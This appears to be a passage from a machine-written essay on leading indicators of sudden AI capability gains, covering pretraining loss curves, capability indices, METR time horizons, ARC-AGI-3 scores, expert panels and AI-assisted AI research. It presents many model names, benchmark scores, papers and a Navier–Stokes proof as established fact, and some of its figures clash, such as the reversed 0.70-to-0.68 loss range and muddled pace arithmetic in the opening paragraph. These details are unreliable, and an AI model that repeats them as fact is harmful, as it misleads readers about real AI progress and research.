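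OpenAI has now made a forecast of this kind. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace METR fitted, a model would reach 0.70 about five months after one at 0.76, and 0.68 after another month or two. At the old pace, the same steps would have taken about three to four years. Unlike most predictions about AI, the forecast has a measurable condition. But OpenAI doesn't say which abilities it expects, so almost any impressive result in 2027 could count in the forecast's favour.

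The loss curve also did not show the transition to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI capability scale and o3 scored 149. That 22-point difference is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Writing out a chain of thought does not lower the loss, so someone who had watched only the loss curve would have seen no change in 2024.

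This chart arguably contains a false alarm too. GPT-4.5 looks far ahead of its time because it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from more than a year later, but it had a lower ECI score than the older o1.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he has reservations about using it as a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models and hardly changed their loss, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. Lorica highlights two related problems from Anthropic's post. Companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

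Ivanov tried to estimate how much the loss leaves out. The data were 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and about a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted

ECI = constant − b × loss + 6.9 × years

where b is a positive constant and the loss is adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The fit was good (R² = 0.90). Two models with the same loss and release dates a year apart would differ by 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress would have continued even if nobody had lowered the loss at all. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. It would probably change if companies could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into the rest.

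### Why the capability indices did not bend

If loss tracks intelligence even partly, a break as sharp as the one in February should also appear in other measures. Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) broke its trend around that time. On 5 December, three METR researchers published a note on why no such break has appeared in other measures.

The hypothesis in METR's note, as Techkoll summarises it, is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to check a calculation or try another approach. Benchmarks in ECI and MCI let a model write at length, so either ability can raise its score. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens from 2024 to 2025 and mainly in prediction in 2026, while the two abilities combined rose at a steady rate. METR publishes such notes with less review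 than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

OpenAI's ECI scores are consistent with this. The company's best score rose faster in the year to August 2025, when the loss was nearly flat apart from GPT-4.5, than in the next year, which included the first six months of the steep fall. The note also suggests a test using a benchmark that restricts every model to very short answers. If the researchers are right, this benchmark should show the break of 2026 and little of the earlier gain from reasoning.

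The hypothesis is discouraging for forecasters. It implies that the indicator that moved first did not raise the overall rate of progress, because another source of improvement slowed at the same time. There may also be a delay, since developers need time to build good products on a new pretrained network.

Epoch AI's index remains the best public measure of overall progress. Ivanov puts its current trend at 16.6 points a year for the leading models. The figure in Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and other models is 14 points, probably because the two fits use different models and dates. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025, at 154.0.

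Single scores are too uncertain to reveal a small jump. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about five months of progress at the current rate. Outsiders also can't test a model until it is released, so the index shows a jump only after it has happened. Agreement between ECI and MCI is less reassuring than it seems, because developers try to do well on the kinds of benchmark both indices contain.

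Google DeepMind scores its models on an internal index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because the index could keep rising at the same rate while the causes of the rise changed, as METR's note proposes for OpenAI. Outsiders can't check this because Google has not published the scores or the tests behind them.

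### Time horizons after the old tasks ran out

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates, from 20 November. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

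METR needed new tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, as of March, the old set had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

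Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to use such figures. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40. After Opus 4.6, that looked far too low, and Cotra guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, but it is based on different tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. Either the February estimate was too high or an hour of the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour of the old ones.

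The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If people really need twice as long for every task, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that depends on the length of the task could distort the trend. One such error would arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, which ErnestScribbler says the public data can't rule out.

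The concept of a time horizon may also stop working for longer projects. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, but a team can split almost any year-long project into smaller pieces. If so, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might complete projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task. Still, it is one way a smooth rise in time horizons could suddenly widen what AI can do.

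The measure's main weakness is that it covers a narrow range of tasks, and METR has begun to address this with tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has similarly found that its models do less well on real work that its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

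These coarse grades may be more useful than the precise horizons for forecasting a jump in generality, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to the work being graded. Rapid improvement on that work would mean that developers had either found a way around this difficulty or no longer needed reinforcement learning to make progress on it.

### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of generality, the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

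The rise from 1 to 79 percent in eight months is a gain of 5.9 in log-odds, compared with 3.5 for FrontierMath in all of 2025. This is good evidence that the improvements of 2026 were not confined to proofs. The test is too new to have an earlier trend, so it's harder to say how much of a jump this was. The result also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

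The test was a poor advance warning. Its scores were close to zero less than six months before the Navier–Stokes proof, and someone who relied on them in March would have expected models to struggle with anything new for some time. Models can improve a lot before their scores rise from near zero, as with all-or-nothing marking. ARC Prize could partly fix this by publishing finer measures, such as how many of a game's rules a model works out before it fails.

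Such tests are also useful only for a short time. Sarma and colleagues find that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and at the current rate scores on ARC-AGI-3 will do so in less than one.

### Standing panels of experts

Panels such as LEAP could in principle show experts changing their minds before an event. But AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 surprised the LEAP panel, as it did nearly everyone else, and the panel's members still expect broader milestones to be far off. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

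The panel gave these answers before the prize problems were solved, so the next round will show how much the solutions change its forecasts. If the dates barely move, either the panel sees mathematics as a special case or its members are not following events closely. If the dates move by a decade, the panel will be reacting to news.

Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a survey question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A small change in method can therefore look like a change in opinion, so only a panel that keeps its wording fixed can show a trend. Sarma and colleagues also think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s.

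Panels could connect one indicator to another, which no curve can do. Nobody seems to have asked LEAP's experts what a model with a loss of 0.70 will score on the Remote Labor Index. Their answers might be poor, but they would be the first direct response to Yudkowsky's objection, and anyone could check them within a year or so.

### How much AI research AI does

Sarma and colleagues regard the speed-up of AI research by AI as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. If AI makes research faster, that should itself produce better models some months later, in whatever fields the researchers choose. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

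Unfortunately, this is also the hardest indicator for outsiders to see. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. Every company has the same reason to keep quiet, and Sarma and colleagues think that getting comparable numbers may require an agreement between companies, or one arranged by governments.

### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Lead time | Breadth | Who can see it | Known misses |
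|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Months before release, for the developer | Text in general, but OpenAI reports it only for code | OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve | Missed reasoning models; overrated GPT-4.5 |
| ECI and MCI | None, since testing follows release | Many benchmarks, with a tilt towards code and mathematics | Everyone | Nearly flat in the year before reasoning models |
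| Time horizon | None for outsiders | Mostly software | Everyone, for public models | Levels uncertain by a factor of two or more |
| Google DeepMind's index | Possibly some months | Unknown | Google | No public record |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None so far | Unfamiliar games | Everyone | Under 1% six months before the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Expert panels | Years, in principle | Anything a question can describe | Everyone | Research mathematics in 2026 |
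| AI's share of AI research | Perhaps some months | AI development | Developers and a few auditors | Too new to judge |

The early indicators are the ones companies keep private. OpenAI's loss departed from its trend around February 2026 and the Navier–Stokes proof came in September, so the company had about half a year's notice that something had changed. It may have had more, because the chart dates most models by their release and OpenAI would have known their losses earlier. Everyone else saw the curve 11 weeks after the proof.

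### What would count as a warning

Given GPT-4.5, a fall in one company's loss is not enough by itself to expect new abilities soon. The signal would be much stronger if loss fell well below trend at several companies within a few months, because a backlog at one company could not explain that. It would also be stronger if the fall appeared on web pages and scientific papers as well as code, and if loss were measured per character of text so that a new tokenizer couldn't affect it. Even all of this together would not indicate which abilities to expect.

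The best early sign of greater breadth would be occasional success on work that no computer can grade. Minerva similarly produced some correct solutions that were not selected, before reasoning models appeared. Today's equivalent would be a model that designs a useful evaluation one time in 50, or picks a research direction that experts later judge to be right. METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" may be the start of this, but it covers only one type of task and relies on a few human judges. Similar changes in several unrelated kinds of work, such as legal advice, teaching and experimental design, would be a real warning.

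Sarma and colleagues propose two thresholds at which people who expect slow progress should reconsider: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. To reach the first threshold, taken as two working weeks (80 hours), METR's 50 percent horizon would have to double about 1.6 times from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around May 2027. Horizons for 80 percent success are about five times shorter, so requiring that success rate moves the date to the beginning of 2028. Both dates assume that the current pace holds and that METR can still find tasks long enough to measure such long horizons.

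Someone should also write down now what would count as a false alarm, and OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a convenient case. If its models reach that range, the forecast will have failed unless they show a break in at least two fields other than mathematics and programming within a year. Such breaks would mark the first time that anyone outside a company had a number to watch before a jump in generality.
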